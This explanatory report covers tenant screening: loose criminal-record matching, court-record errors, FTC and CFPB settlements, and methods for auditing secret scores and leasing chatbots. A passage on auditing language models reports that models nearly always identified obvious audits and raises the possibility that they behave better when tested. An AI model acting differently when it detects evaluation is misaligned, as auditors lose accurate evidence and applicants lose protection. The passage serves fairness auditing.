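The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) describes in detail how RealPage matched criminal records to applicants from 2012 to 2017. Suppose Anthony Jones, born October 15, 1967, applied for an apartment and had no middle name.

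1. The software collected his name and birth date. If the landlord had also ordered a credit report, it added any other names and birth dates listed there, such as a maiden name.
2. It searched criminal records nationwide for the exact surname Jones.
3. It compared first names loosely, accepting any that shared the first three letters, sounded alike or matched an initial.
4. It compared birth dates, using only the parts that the criminal record contained.
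5. It removed some of the results. It dropped records with a different middle name if the applicant had given one, records of the other gender if the application stated his gender, and most records from states where he had never lived, other than the state where the apartment was.
6. It sent the rest to the landlord almost immediately, and RealPage had no procedure for checking them.

| Criminal record | Result | Reason |
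|---|---|---|
| Antonio Jones, October 15, 1967 | Match | The first three letters agree |
| Antoinette Jones, October 15, 1967 | Match, unless the application gave his gender | The first three letters agree |
| David Anthony Jones, October 15, 1967 | Match | He had no middle name, so his first name could match someone else's |
| Anthony Jones, October 15, 1968 | Match | With an exact first name, the year could be off by one |
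| Antonio Jones, 1967 | Match | The record gave only a year, and a loose first name was still enough |
| Antonio Jones, October 15, 1968 | No match | The one-year allowance required an exact first name |

The fifth record is the most worrying because it combines a loose name match with a partial birth date. Suppose a state's criminal records include 5,000 people named Jones, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years, and 50 of them have a first name beginning with "Ant". If the records give full birth dates, an Anthony Jones with no record has about one chance in 365 of being falsely matched to at least one of those 50 people. If the records give only the year, his chance is nearly two in three. Even if the screening requires the exact first name, and 25 of the 50 are Anthonys, he still has a 40 percent chance of a false match.

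How common his surname is matters just as much. If it were a tenth as common, there would be 5 similar names instead of 50, and his risk under the year-only rule would fall to about one in ten. A group whose members share a smaller number of surnames will therefore get more false matches, even though the software applies the same rule to everyone.

### How often the records are wrong

The largest study of errors in court files, *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021), examined more than 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states. On average, 22 percent either left it unclear how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history. The researchers, from Princeton University's Eviction Lab, also measured how the errors affect eviction rates, according to NLIHC's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020). Those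 effects matter to anyone who uses court statistics to prove a disparity at step one of the burden-shifting test.

The 22 percent figure counts both unclear and false court records, and it is not the error rate of screening reports. A company might fix some of these problems by checking the file, or add new ones by matching a record to the wrong person. But the figure does mean that a company can copy court data perfectly and still give landlords a lot of unreliable information.

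The CFPB's evidence comes from renters, who submitted about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems With Tenant Background Checks* (2022). The bureau analyzed more than 24,000 of them and held focus groups with 44 renters for its *Consumer Snapshot* (2022), according to NLIHC's *CFPB Releases Joint Reports on Problems in Tenant Background Screenings* (2022). Nearly two-thirds of the complaints alleged false, misleading or outdated information, Money (2022) reported. The CFPB's companion report on the industry drew mostly on companies' marketing, lawsuits and enforcement actions.

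Complaints show which errors renters notice, but not how common those errors are. Some complaints may be mistaken, and many renters with a bad report never complain because they don't know which company wrote it. Nobody can therefore convert the two-thirds figure from a share of complaints into a share of reports.

In May 2020, The Markup, a nonprofit news site, and The New York Times published a joint investigation of hundreds of federal lawsuits filed against screening companies over the previous decade. The reporters found that matches based on partial names or incomplete birth dates had wrongly labeled applicants as criminals, sex offenders or people who didn't pay their debts. Usually, no one at the screening company had looked at these reports before landlords received them. Lawsuits overrepresent the worst errors, so the investigation is better evidence of how false matches happen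 than of how often they do.

### What "maximum possible accuracy" requires

The FCRA's accuracy duty concerns procedures, so a company with a careless method can break the law even if most of its reports are correct. An auditor should therefore collect evidence of both the error rate and what the company did once it knew about the errors.

A court can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice, up to $4,983 each under the limit in force since January 2025. In the cases against RealPage, AppFolio and RentGrow, the government stressed that each company had received complaints or disputes for years without fixing the problem.

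The government has also treated a misleading report as an inaccurate one. Each of the six entries in the RentGrow example came from a real case, but the report as a whole gave a false picture of the applicant. All four companies settled, so no court ruled on that interpretation in these cases.

### The enforcement cases

In October 2018, the FTC announced a settlement with RealPage, which it charged with combining the matching rule described above with weak filters and no checks. Some reports mixed the records of several people with different names, and some sex offender results showed photographs of different people. RealPage agreed to pay $3 million, then the FTC's largest civil penalty against a background screening company. At the maximum penalty then, $3,817 per violation, that sum would cover fewer than 800 violations over almost six years.

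The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2018) did little more than repeat the statute. It required RealPage to maintain reasonable accuracy procedures, file a compliance report after one year and keep records of complaints, but it set no matching standard. RealPage neither admitted nor denied the charges. In a statement on the settlement, the company argued that the FTC had questioned only a "minuscule fraction" of its results and that the order required no change to its current practices. According to Bondarenko's *Tenant screener RealPage pays $3M for imprecise criminal records tool* (2018), the company also said that the FTC could not name a single tenant whom RealPage had linked to the wrong record, that loose matching was common in the industry, and that it had used new matching technology since September 2017. The FTC had alleged numerous wrong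 links, but its complaint did not identify any of the tenants.

In 2020 the FTC settled with AppFolio, which sells tenant screening reports to property managers. The FTC alleged that until at least April 2019, AppFolio passed on a vendor's criminal and eviction records without adequate procedures for checking them. Some records belonged to people whose name or birth date didn't match the applicant's. Others had a missing or wrong offense, date or outcome, or appeared more than once. The FTC also alleged that AppFolio reported eviction cases and non-conviction criminal charges that were more than seven years old. AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million, stop reporting those old records and maintain reasonable accuracy procedures.

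The 2023 case against TransUnion's rental screening unit concerned eviction records, which the unit bought from LexisNexis. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that until April 2021 it often listed several events from one case as separate evictions. It reported filings without mentioning that judges had dismissed them months or years earlier, and sometimes reported that a landlord had won a case that a judge had dismissed. It labeled the sum a landlord claimed as the "Judgment Amount", although no court had awarded it. It also lacked reasonable procedures for keeping out sealed records, and in many instances it did not tell renters which vendor had supplied a record.

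TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million, of which $11 million was compensation and $4 million a penalty. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) covers people who had successfully disputed an eviction record, as well as people whom TransUnion had recommended rejecting because of an eviction case with no recorded outcome. TransUnion had to write procedures to keep these out of its reports:

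- sealed records
- eviction cases without a final outcome
- more than one filing from the same case
- any filing other than the latest one that shows the outcome
- any sum other than a final judgment or a payment toward it

TransUnion must also analyze disputes for their root causes, and a committee has to meet at least quarterly and report to the board. These terms bind only TransUnion, but they are far more specific than RealPage's, and an auditor can turn each one into a test. They are also stricter than many landlords would like, because a pending eviction case cannot appear at all, even one for three months' unpaid rent. TransUnion neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said it had already changed how it reports eviction records, according to Kiplinger's *TransUnion Fined $23M For Tenant Screening, Credit Freezes*. The order that the CFPB ended in November 2025 was a separate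 one about credit freezes (National Law Review, *CFPB Terminates 2023 Consent Order Against a National Consumer Reporting Agency*, 2025).

Private lawsuits have addressed many of the same problems. TransUnion's rental unit agreed in 2022 to pay $11.5 million and change some practices, according to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Alleges TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions Submitted Grossly Inaccurate Report*. A court approved that settlement days before the FTC announced its own (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Trans Union Settles for $15 Million With CFPB and FTC* (2023)). In a suit over expunged criminal records, RealPage agreed to a two-year injunction to keep them out of its screening databases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stokes v. Realpage* puts the fund for people with expunged records at $143,000, with payments of up to $1,100 per person.

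In the newest case, the Justice Department sued the Massachusetts company RentGrow on July 9, 2026, after a referral from the FTC, and RentGrow agreed to pay $2.25 million. Besides duplicates, the complaint covered RentGrow's use of a LexisNexis database to find applicants' old addresses and missing middle names. This information helped RentGrow's vendors attach court records to applicants, but RentGrow did not disclose the source to applicants who asked for their files, so anyone falsely matched this way could not have found out where the error started.

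RentGrow also mishandled disputes. It classified complaints about duplicates, and about records that had changed since the report, as "invalid" and took no further action. In March 2024 it confirmed that it still did this for changed civil court records. RentGrow did act on a different kind of dispute from one applicant. It had listed 15 criminal charges in seven records and found that the applicant did not meet the landlord's criteria. When the applicant replied that none of the records were a match, RentGrow removed all 15 charges and changed the result to an acceptance.

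The order requires RentGrow to have procedures to prevent duplicates and bars it from misleading applicants about updated reports, according to the FTC's summary. RentGrow admitted no wrongdoing and must report on its compliance within a year (Orrick, *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company*, 2026). GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations* says a federal court has since entered the order.

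### What became of the CFPB's guidance

The three advisory opinions that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025 covered most of these errors. In the 2021 opinion, the bureau warned companies against matching records by name alone, as Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal* explains. The two opinions from January 2024 called for procedures to keep out duplicate and expunged records, include the outcome of criminal charges and identify sources of information, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

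The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents, including these opinions. The bureau said it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It did not dispute the content of any of the documents and left open reinstating some of them, but it does not want people to rely on them in the meantime.

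The withdrawal of the 2024 opinions has had limited effect on the law. Fourteen months later, the FTC and the Justice Department accused RentGrow of reporting duplicates and hiding a source, two of the practices the opinions had addressed, and based the case on the statute alone. An auditor can still use the opinions as a list of known errors, but should cite the statute and the settlements as authority.

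### Why accuracy and disparate impact need separate tests

Suppose 5 percent of the applicants in each of two groups truly have a disqualifying record, and the screening company finds all of them. Among everyone else, it wrongly matches 1 percent of group A and 3 percent of group B to a stranger's record. For 10,000 applicants from each group, the results would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
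| Flagged correctly | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged because of a false match | 95 | 285 |
| Passed | 9,405 | 9,215 |
| Pass rate | 94.05% | 92.15% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 16% | 36% |

More than a third of the flags in group B are wrong, and members of group B without a record are three times as likely as their counterparts in group A to lose an apartment because of a stranger's record. The adverse impact ratio is still 0.98, which looks harmless. If 60 percent of applicants are in group A and 40 percent in group B, an auditor would need about 2,800 applicants for the gap in pass rates to be statistically significant.

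Screening can also produce a disparity when every record is correct. If 5 percent of one group and 30 percent of another have a record, and the screen rejects everyone with one, the ratio of the second group's pass rate to the first's is 0.74.

The two tests overlap if a plaintiff challenges the matching rule itself as the practice that causes the disparity, which a plaintiff could do. In the example, correct matching would give both groups a pass rate of 95 percent, so the false matches cause the whole gap. A defendant would struggle to justify them because a stranger's conviction has no bearing on the applicant. The argument that worked for CoreLogic would also be weaker for the screening company here, because landlords choose lookback periods but do not write matching rules. A court might still decide that the landlord's denial broke the causal link between the company and the harm, and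 the gap might be too small to persuade a judge.

False matches also weaken a landlord's evidence at step two. If 20 percent of people with a real record and 10 percent of everyone else would fall behind on rent, then 18.4 percent of flagged applicants in group A would fall behind, compared with 16.4 percent in group B. The filter would predict less well for group B only because a larger share of that group's flags come from other people's records.

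### The companies' defense

Screening companies reply that courts give them too little identifying information, and the Anthony Jones example supports them. When a record includes only a birth year, even an exact match on his first name leaves a large chance of error, and software can't find a birth date that the court has withheld. If a company ignored every such record, it would clear many innocent applicants but miss some people who do have a record.

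However, this defense covers only part of the problem. Incomplete identifiers don't explain why a company counts one eviction case twice, reports a dismissed case as a win for the landlord, or keeps a charge for more than seven years. They also don't explain every false match. In Antoinette Jones's case, RealPage's software accepted the match even though the record gave a complete first name and birth date.

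A company can also have a person check uncertain matches. The CFPB puts the cost at about seven dollars each, so checking all 785 flags in group B would cost about $5,500. That is 55 cents for each of the 10,000 applicants, a small fraction of the price of a report. Manual checks would slow some reports, and the court file would not always show whether the record is the applicant's. The company could then ask the applicant or leave the record out. The defense is therefore reasonable if the company checked a record and could not resolve it, but weak if it never checked.

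### How to audit the records

The auditor should start with a random sample of flags rather than with disputed reports, because people who dispute a report have already noticed a problem. In the example above, a sample of 200 flags from each group would be large enough. It would put the share of wrong flags at roughly 11 to 21 percent for group A and 30 to 43 percent for group B. At seven dollars each, the 400 checks would cost $2,800.

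The auditor should next compare each flag with the court's own file, not the broker's copy, and record whether the name, full birth date and address fit the applicant, how and when the case ended, whether the court has sealed it, and how many entries in the report came from it. The auditor can then sort the flags into four categories: correct, right person but wrong details, wrong person, and impossible to tell. The results should list the last category separately. If 32 of 200 flags are wrong and 20 are impossible to resolve, the error rate is between 16 and 26 percent.

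The auditor should report two rates for each group. One is the share of flags that are wrong, which shows how far a landlord can trust a flag. The other is the false match rate, the share of applicants without a record whom the software flags, which is the better test of the matching rule. The two rates can lead to different conclusions. If only 1 percent of a group had a true record, about half of its flags would be wrong even with a false match rate of 1 percent. The auditor should also search court files for some of the applicants who passed, since a company can lower its false match rate with a matching rule that also misses real records.

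BISG is a poor way to sort applicants into racial groups here because the surnames it uses also affect the risk of a false match. If applicants have not stated their race, the auditor can compare error rates for common and rare surnames without estimating race.

The screening company can also test for false matches directly by running invented applicants through a copy of its matching software, using common surnames from the Census Bureau's table and random birth dates. Invented applicants have no records, so every match is false. Repeating the run without a middle name and then without a gender, two fields that RealPage's filters depended on, would show how much each missing field matters.

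Finally, the auditor should track disputes from start to finish, by group and by type of error. An ordinary screening company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. A reseller, which assembles reports from other companies' databases as RentGrow does, has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. It must correct its own mistakes within 20 days and forward other disputes to the company that supplied the record. A renter could therefore wait more than a month, and the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else by then.

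The auditor should read the letters sent to landlords as well as those sent to applicants, because the date that matters is when the landlord receives a corrected report. RentGrow told some applicants who had won a dispute that it had notified the property of the update. But when the correction did not change the overall result, it told the landlord only that there were "no changes to the applicant's screening result".

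## How can a score be audited when the vendor keeps the model secret?

An auditor can learn something about a secret screening score at every level of access, from one applicant's rejection letter to the vendor's code and data. Outside tests are good at catching flat refusals, wrong records and unequal treatment by leasing staff or chatbots. Proving that the score itself has a disparate impact usually requires data on a whole applicant pool, which outsiders rarely get without an investigation or a lawsuit.

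### What each party can see

Mary Louis, one of the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case, waited more than two months for a decision on her apartment and uploaded one document after another. Shelterforce (2025) reports that the management company then emailed her that her credit score was too low. A legal aid lawyer explained months later that the owners had used a SafeRent product. *A Home for Digital Equity* reports that Louis says her landlord references could show sixteen years of on-time rent. It also reports that she blames debts unrelated to housing, and she may be right, but she had no way to check.

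The FCRA entitles applicants to see their files, but not "risk scores" or other predictors. A landlord who rejects someone because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it. However, the Act defines a credit score by its use in lending, so a screening company can argue that the rule doesn't cover a score built to predict how a tenancy will go.

Landlords often have little information about how a score was produced. In TechEquity's California survey, 38 percent of landlords received a score or a recommendation without the underlying records. RentGrow puts a letter grade at the top of its reports. In a 2019 sample report, Naborly, which another screening firm later bought, rated an applicant's "suitability to the rental property", and TechEquity could not find out how it reached that rating.

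Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids stealing a secret but generally allows people to work it out from how a product behaves, although a vendor's contract may bar its customers from trying. Trade secrecy also does not block a lawsuit. A judge can order a vendor to produce its formula and let only the lawyers and experts in the case read it.

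| | Can usually see | What secrecy keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The denial notice, the records in her file, sometimes the score | The formula and everyone else's results |
| Landlord | The score or recommendation, her own minimum, how her own tenants turned out | The formula and often the vendor's testing |
| Regulator | Whatever it demands in an investigation, including code and data | Little, though the vendor can contest the demand |
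| Court | Whatever the judge orders the vendor to produce | Little from the experts, but much from the public |

### Notices and file requests

A rejected applicant can start with the adverse action notice and a request for her file. These can show that a named company's report contributed to the denial, and they can reveal a false match or a dismissed eviction case. They cannot show how much any record counted toward the score, and one applicant's file cannot reveal a disparity between groups.

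The process can also be slow. CoreLogic asked Carmen Arroyo for a power of attorney, and she did not learn which record had kept her son out of the apartment until more than seven months after the denial.

Landlords could make this route more useful at little cost. Like HUD, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) advises landlords to publish their screening standards. It also wants them to tell applicants when a report contributed to a denial and to invite explanations of bad records at the application stage. It recommends inviting explanations that early because, it says, most people lack the time or money to appeal once the landlord has decided. Publishing the standards also helps auditors, because a published minimum score is a specific rule they can test.

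### Reports donated by renters

Pooling many renters' files avoids some of the limits of a single file. Wonyoung So, a researcher at MIT, set up OpenTSS, a project that offered renters $100 for a copy of their screening report, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund it. A collection like this can show which facts each company reports, how often it lists a filing without an outcome, and whether applicants with similar records get different scores. If 40 people scored by the same company also sent in their landlords' decisions, the collection might reveal the minimum score for approval.

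Screening reports donated by applicants can't be used to estimate pass rates, because donors are not a random sample. Suppose a company recommends rejecting 10 percent of applicants, and rejected applicants are five times as likely as others to donate. Rejections would then make up 36 percent of the donated reports. The measured gap between racial groups would also be wrong if, for example, rejected Black applicants were more likely to donate than rejected white applicants.

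Donated data have worked better elsewhere. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri worked with nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate the effects of a proposed formula for allocating home care. Tenant groups could do something similar with a screening filter whose settings they know. If the score is secret, they would have the applicants' data but no formula to apply to it.

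### Paired testing

An auditor can send matched pairs of testers to a landlord and calculate how easily chance could explain the results. Suppose 100 pairs, each with one white and one Black tester, apply to the landlord's buildings. In 82 pairs both testers get the same answer, in 14 only the white tester gets an offer, and in 4 only the Black tester does. If race made no difference, the 18 split results should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4, in either direction, would happen about 3 percent of the time.

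If matched testers of different races were treated differently, that would be good evidence of disparate treatment by staff. Such tests would be much less useful for auditing a score, because software that ignores race gives two matched applicants the same number. Testers would also have trouble getting a score. Screening companies check Social Security numbers, so invented applicants would fail the identity check, and real testers seldom have matching credit histories. Most testing therefore stops at the first phone call, email or viewing.

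In a large recent example, the Housing Rights Initiative, a watchdog group, filed complaints in July 2026 against Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, with agencies in six states and Washington, D.C. Cohen Milstein's *More Than 100 Civil Rights Violations Filed in Multi-State Enforcement Action* (2026), a press release from the group's law firm, alleges 114 violations of state and local law. Since October 2025, testers had been calling Greystar buildings to ask about an available apartment and then whether they could pay with a housing voucher. An agent in Santa Clara, California, said, "we don't participate in the program". In Arlington, Virginia, two testers called the same building on the same day, and each heard that it took no vouchers. Greystar told Multifamily Dive that it trains its staff and expects them to obey the law.

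The calls are strong evidence about Greystar's policy. Where state law forbids refusing vouchers, a plain refusal can be the violation, so the testers did not need matching callers without vouchers. Similar answers in seven jurisdictions are harder to explain as agents misunderstanding the rules than a single refusal would be, but they don't prove that Greystar's headquarters ordered the refusals. The release gives the number of refusals but not the total number of calls, so it does not show how often Greystar turns voucher holders away.

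In one of the calls, an agent in Jersey City told a tester that he needed an income of three times the rent for a $3,125 studio. That rule would require $112,500 a year if it applied to the full rent, but $21,600 if a voucher left the tenant paying $600 a month and it applied only to his share. An auditor with access to the screening software could check whether its income filter uses the full rent or the tenant's share. The calls are not evidence about a screening model, because the agents refused before anyone had applied and no software had scored the testers.

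Testers can sometimes find out what the software itself does when its effect is visible to the public. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) says that its testers, along with a review of listings, found that Tenant Turner's platform let landlords limit voucher holders' ability to book their own viewings. The testers did not need the source code because they could see whether the booking option was available. Tenant Turner replies that voucher holders could still contact landlords directly and that the limits depended on criteria each landlord set. The complaint therefore raises the question of who wrote the rule, as the CrimSAFE case did.

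Testers also have to establish who was speaking for the building. The Real Deal's *Jamison under fire for turning away Section 8 applicants* (2025) reports that testers in Los Angeles heard that buildings owned by the landlord Jamison were waiting for "city approvals" or "inspections" before they could take vouchers. A spokesperson pointed to another company, Tripalink, which had leased the buildings and agreed to follow the law. According to the article, California landlords have been required since January 2024 to consider other proof that a voucher holder can pay before rejecting her on credit history alone. A tester in California could therefore check a credit score policy by asking what other proof the landlord would accept.

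### Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can submit applications to a model can test it without reading its formula. In a controlled query, the auditor scores the same applicant twice with one fact changed. Suppose an auditor scores 200 realistic profiles, each with and without a voucher. If no score changes, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that a voucher affects the score of fewer than about 1.5 percent of similar profiles. That would be direct evidence that the score ignores vouchers, as the plaintiffs in the SafeRent case alleged.

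Controlled queries can also show how much a record changes a score. If adding one dismissed eviction filing lowers most scores by 60 points, a landlord who requires a score of at least 500 will reject people who would have scored between 500 and 559 without the filing.

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the simplest legal use of such queries. The auditor specifies a rule the software must follow, sends it inputs, and stops at the first output that breaks the rule. That output is enough to prove a violation of a flat prohibition, such as a ban on using race, but a long run of good outputs does not prove compliance, because the next input might fail. No single output can prove disparate impact, so to measure it the auditor has to combine the query results with data on how many applicants in each group have the record in question.

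Outsiders can't easily run controlled queries on a commercial score, because each request needs a real person's file and a customer account. The vendor can run them, and so can a landlord if the contract allows it. Language models are far easier to query, so most of the recent research is about them.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested four small open language models on mortgage decisions. Each model received financially identical versions of real applications, one from a mostly minority neighborhood and one from a mostly white one. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. The instruction also widened the racial gap in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a denial,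 which an applicant can hardly contest.

The study did not cover rentals, and the leading commercial models are much more capable than the ones it tested. But tenant screening also uses addresses, so a landlord who asks a language model to rate applicants should test whether an applicant's rating changes when only the address is changed.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got a very different result by changing only the applicant's name. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though their method did detect disparities that they had planted. The models favored the candidate presented first as much as they favored any demographic group.

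The two studies are compatible, since they used different models and changed different facts. Together they suggest that an auditor who swaps names and finds no effect should also vary neighborhoods, and should shuffle the order of applicants when the model compares several at once. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tests models that predict housing placements from social workers' notes. The notes generally omit names and detailed locations, but the paper warns that bias could persist through differences in group size or housing patterns.

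Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always identified obvious audits. If a model behaves better when it detects an audit, the results will be too favorable. Auditors should therefore send requests in the same form and through the same channel as real applicants.

### Chatbots that answer renters

Many landlords now use chatbots to answer questions about prices, vacancies and screening criteria before a leasing agent gets involved. A renter whom the chatbot discourages may never apply, so she will not appear in the landlord's pass rates. According to Multifamily Dive, a fair housing nonprofit sued Harbor Group Management in 2023 over a chatbot that allegedly screened out voucher holders. The same article argues that a chatbot that answers ordinary questions at once but makes a protected group wait 48 hours has a disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Measuring such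 a delay would satisfy only the first step of the legal test, because the landlord could still try to justify it.

Paired testing suits chatbots. The auditor sends two messages that differ only in the mention of a voucher, a child or a wheelchair, and compares whether the chatbot offers a viewing, how long it takes and which documents it requests. Language models can answer differently each time, so the auditor should repeat every pair, perhaps 20 times, in random order. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in other fields, measures whether an agent demands more evidence about candidates from some groups than about others. A leasing chatbot could do the same by asking voucher holders for extra paperwork.

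*AgentFairBench* distinguishes its check, which is run before a system goes into use, from a compliance audit, which uses the system's real applicants. Likewise, invented messages to a leasing chatbot can show that it treats voucher holders worse, but not how many renters it has turned away. The landlord can learn that from the chat logs. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026) that chatbots are changing how much housing providers can see of these early conversations.

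A model could also steer renters toward different neighborhoods by race. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) notes that fair housing groups have traditionally exposed steering by sending paired buyers to the same agent, and researchers now test language models for it. None of the audits described here tested a product that scores rental applicants for a landlord, so they are more useful for their methods than for estimating the size of any disparity in renting.

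### Public records requests

Public housing authorities are government bodies, so anyone can request their contracts with screening companies, sample reports, minimum scores and filter settings. Journalists have obtained reports this way. In *Which Information Matters*, Wonyoung So (2022) combined those reports with samples that companies had published as advertising, 25 reports from 20 companies in all. Four services showed a score that their own software had computed, and CrimSAFE hid the important details of a record. The others listed records without assessing them. Some reports had no field for the type of eviction case, so a landlord could not tell a filing from a judgment.

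TechEquity filed a records request with California's Civil Rights Department for housing complaints that contained the word "score". There were none in the five years before 2018, after which they rose to a peak in 2023, the last year in the data. The increase is weak evidence that scoring causes discrimination, because renters may have become more aware of scores and some complaints may concern ordinary credit scores.

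Public records laws usually exempt trade secrets, so a housing authority may release its minimum score but not the vendor's formula, which it may never have had. Federal rules also affect whom housing authorities accept, so their screening settings may differ from a private landlord's.

### Regulators and courts

Regulators can demand information that outsiders can't get. HUD has subpoena power in Fair Housing Act investigations, and the FTC and state attorneys general can also compel companies to produce documents. The six-step rule RealPage used to match criminal records is public because the FTC investigated the company and described the rule in its complaint. An examiner with this access can establish how a product works, who knew about a problem, and what the company did about it.

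But the FTC published its account of RealPage's rule in 2018, a year after RealPage says it replaced the software. Regulators also have to choose to investigate, and HUD has stopped pursuing most disparate impact cases. When the GAO reviewed housing technology, it interviewed representatives of 12 companies and warned that their answers could not be generalized to the industry. In *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, the advocacy group Upturn urged the FTC to use its powers against unfair scores and recommendations, arguing that they push landlords to reject people without considering their circumstances.

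Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, usually gives the deepest access. An expert can receive the model, its training records and data on several years of applicants, then measure pass rates, remove one input at a time and search for a less discriminatory alternative. No other outside route allows all of this. Discovery in the CoreLogic case produced CrimSAFE settings, sales proposals and training slides that outsiders would never have seen.

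However, a plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss first. The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case took about 14 months to do so, and they settled before the formula could become evidence at trial. Judges often bar experts from using confidential material outside the case, so even if one plaintiff's expert comes to understand a score thoroughly, the next plaintiff may have to start again. Fair housing groups also face stricter limits on suing in federal court in their own name.

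### What landlords do with a score

Even complete access to a model won't show who gets an apartment, because the landlord still has to act on the score. An experiment by So tested how landlords do this, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He recruited 209 people who said they were landlords and asked each to judge 25 invented applicants, for a total of 5,225 decisions. Some landlords saw only that a record existed, others saw its details, and the rest saw a risk level of low, mid or high with the details one click away. He removed the applicants' names so that racial bias about names wouldn't affect the results.

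The acceptance rates below follow from the odds that So reports.

| What the landlord saw | No record | Eviction filing, misdemeanor or unproven charge | Eviction order, felony or sex offender listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| The record's details | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| A risk level, with details one click away | 95% | 62% | 39% |

Landlords accepted applicants with minor records at about the same rate whether or not they saw the details. For eviction records alone, landlords who could read the details accepted 74 percent of people with a filing, dismissal or settlement and 68 percent of people with an eviction order, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing a risk level had a larger effect. A "mid" rating cut the odds of acceptance by 65.4 percent more than the bare mention of a record did, and a "high" rating by 85.8 percent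 more. Landlords who accepted applicants with a mid or high rating also asked for a larger deposit, by about 0.35 to 0.4 months' rent, or $530 to $600 on a $1,500 apartment.

So concluded that landlords show automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's judgment over other available evidence. This is plausible, but the format with risk levels also moved the details behind a link, and some landlords may have rejected people because they never clicked it and saw the details. The participants had no money at stake, and 87 percent of them managed fewer than 10 units. Because So assigned the risk levels himself, the experiment measures how landlords react to a rating and not whether any vendor's rating is accurate.

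Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords in lower-cost markets in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, D.C. Larger and more professional landlords tended to use screening algorithms, while small ones trusted their gut feelings about an applicant's appearance, manner and family, according to the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021). NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021) adds that renters often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial stereotypes.

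That seems to conflict with TechEquity's finding that small owners were more likely than larger ones to follow a recommendation without review. Both can be true if many small landlords never buy a score but those who do rely on it heavily. Figures that So cites from the same interview study fit this explanation, since only about half of landlords with one to five units ran credit, eviction or criminal checks.

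Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon found in interviews that landlords in segregated cities usually choose among applicants of the same race. One building may therefore have almost no white applicants to compare with its Black applicants, so an auditor comparing pass rates has to look across buildings that use the same score.

An audit of the model alone also leaves out the minimum score each landlord requires. Disparity depends on that minimum, so a vendor that tested its model only at a low one could truthfully report less disparity than its stricter customers would produce.

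Exceptions can matter as much. Suppose the landlord in the 1,000-applicant example accepts half of the 120 white applicants who scored below 500 but only a quarter of the 160 Black applicants who did. The final acceptance rates are 90 percent for white applicants and 70 percent for Black applicants, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.78. An audit of final decisions alone would make the landlord's decisions look slightly fairer than the software's, even though she granted exceptions to white applicants at twice the rate. To see this, an auditor needs the scores, the minimum score and the log of exceptions.

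### Legal and ethical limits on outside tests

Courts have accepted audit studies of discrimination as lawful, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), and social scientists generally consider the risk to participants small compared with the benefit. Leasing agents don't consent to take part, so testers should keep contacts short and avoid naming employees in published results. A tester who goes further and reserves an apartment she doesn't want may take it from someone who needs it.

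The law is stricter when a test involves a screening report. The FCRA makes it a crime to obtain a consumer's information from a reporting company under false pretenses, so a researcher can't legally pose as a landlord to pull strangers' files. So's study used invented reports partly because a real check could lower a renter's credit score and expose private information. An auditor who wants real reports should get volunteers' written consent and ask them to request their own files.

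Websites usually forbid fake accounts and automated queries in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a website could still sue for breach of contract. States differ on whether a tester may record a call without the other person's consent.

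### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

A vendor might fear that applicants who knew the formula would game it. This concern is real for facts that are easy to fake, but weaker for the records that matter most in tenant screening. If a score counted the bank balance on the day of application, an applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative for a week. Knowing how much an eviction order counts doesn't help an applicant undo it, and one who pays off an old rental debt to raise her score has done what the landlord wanted. Lenders already have to disclose the main factors behind a credit score, and credit scores are still widely used.

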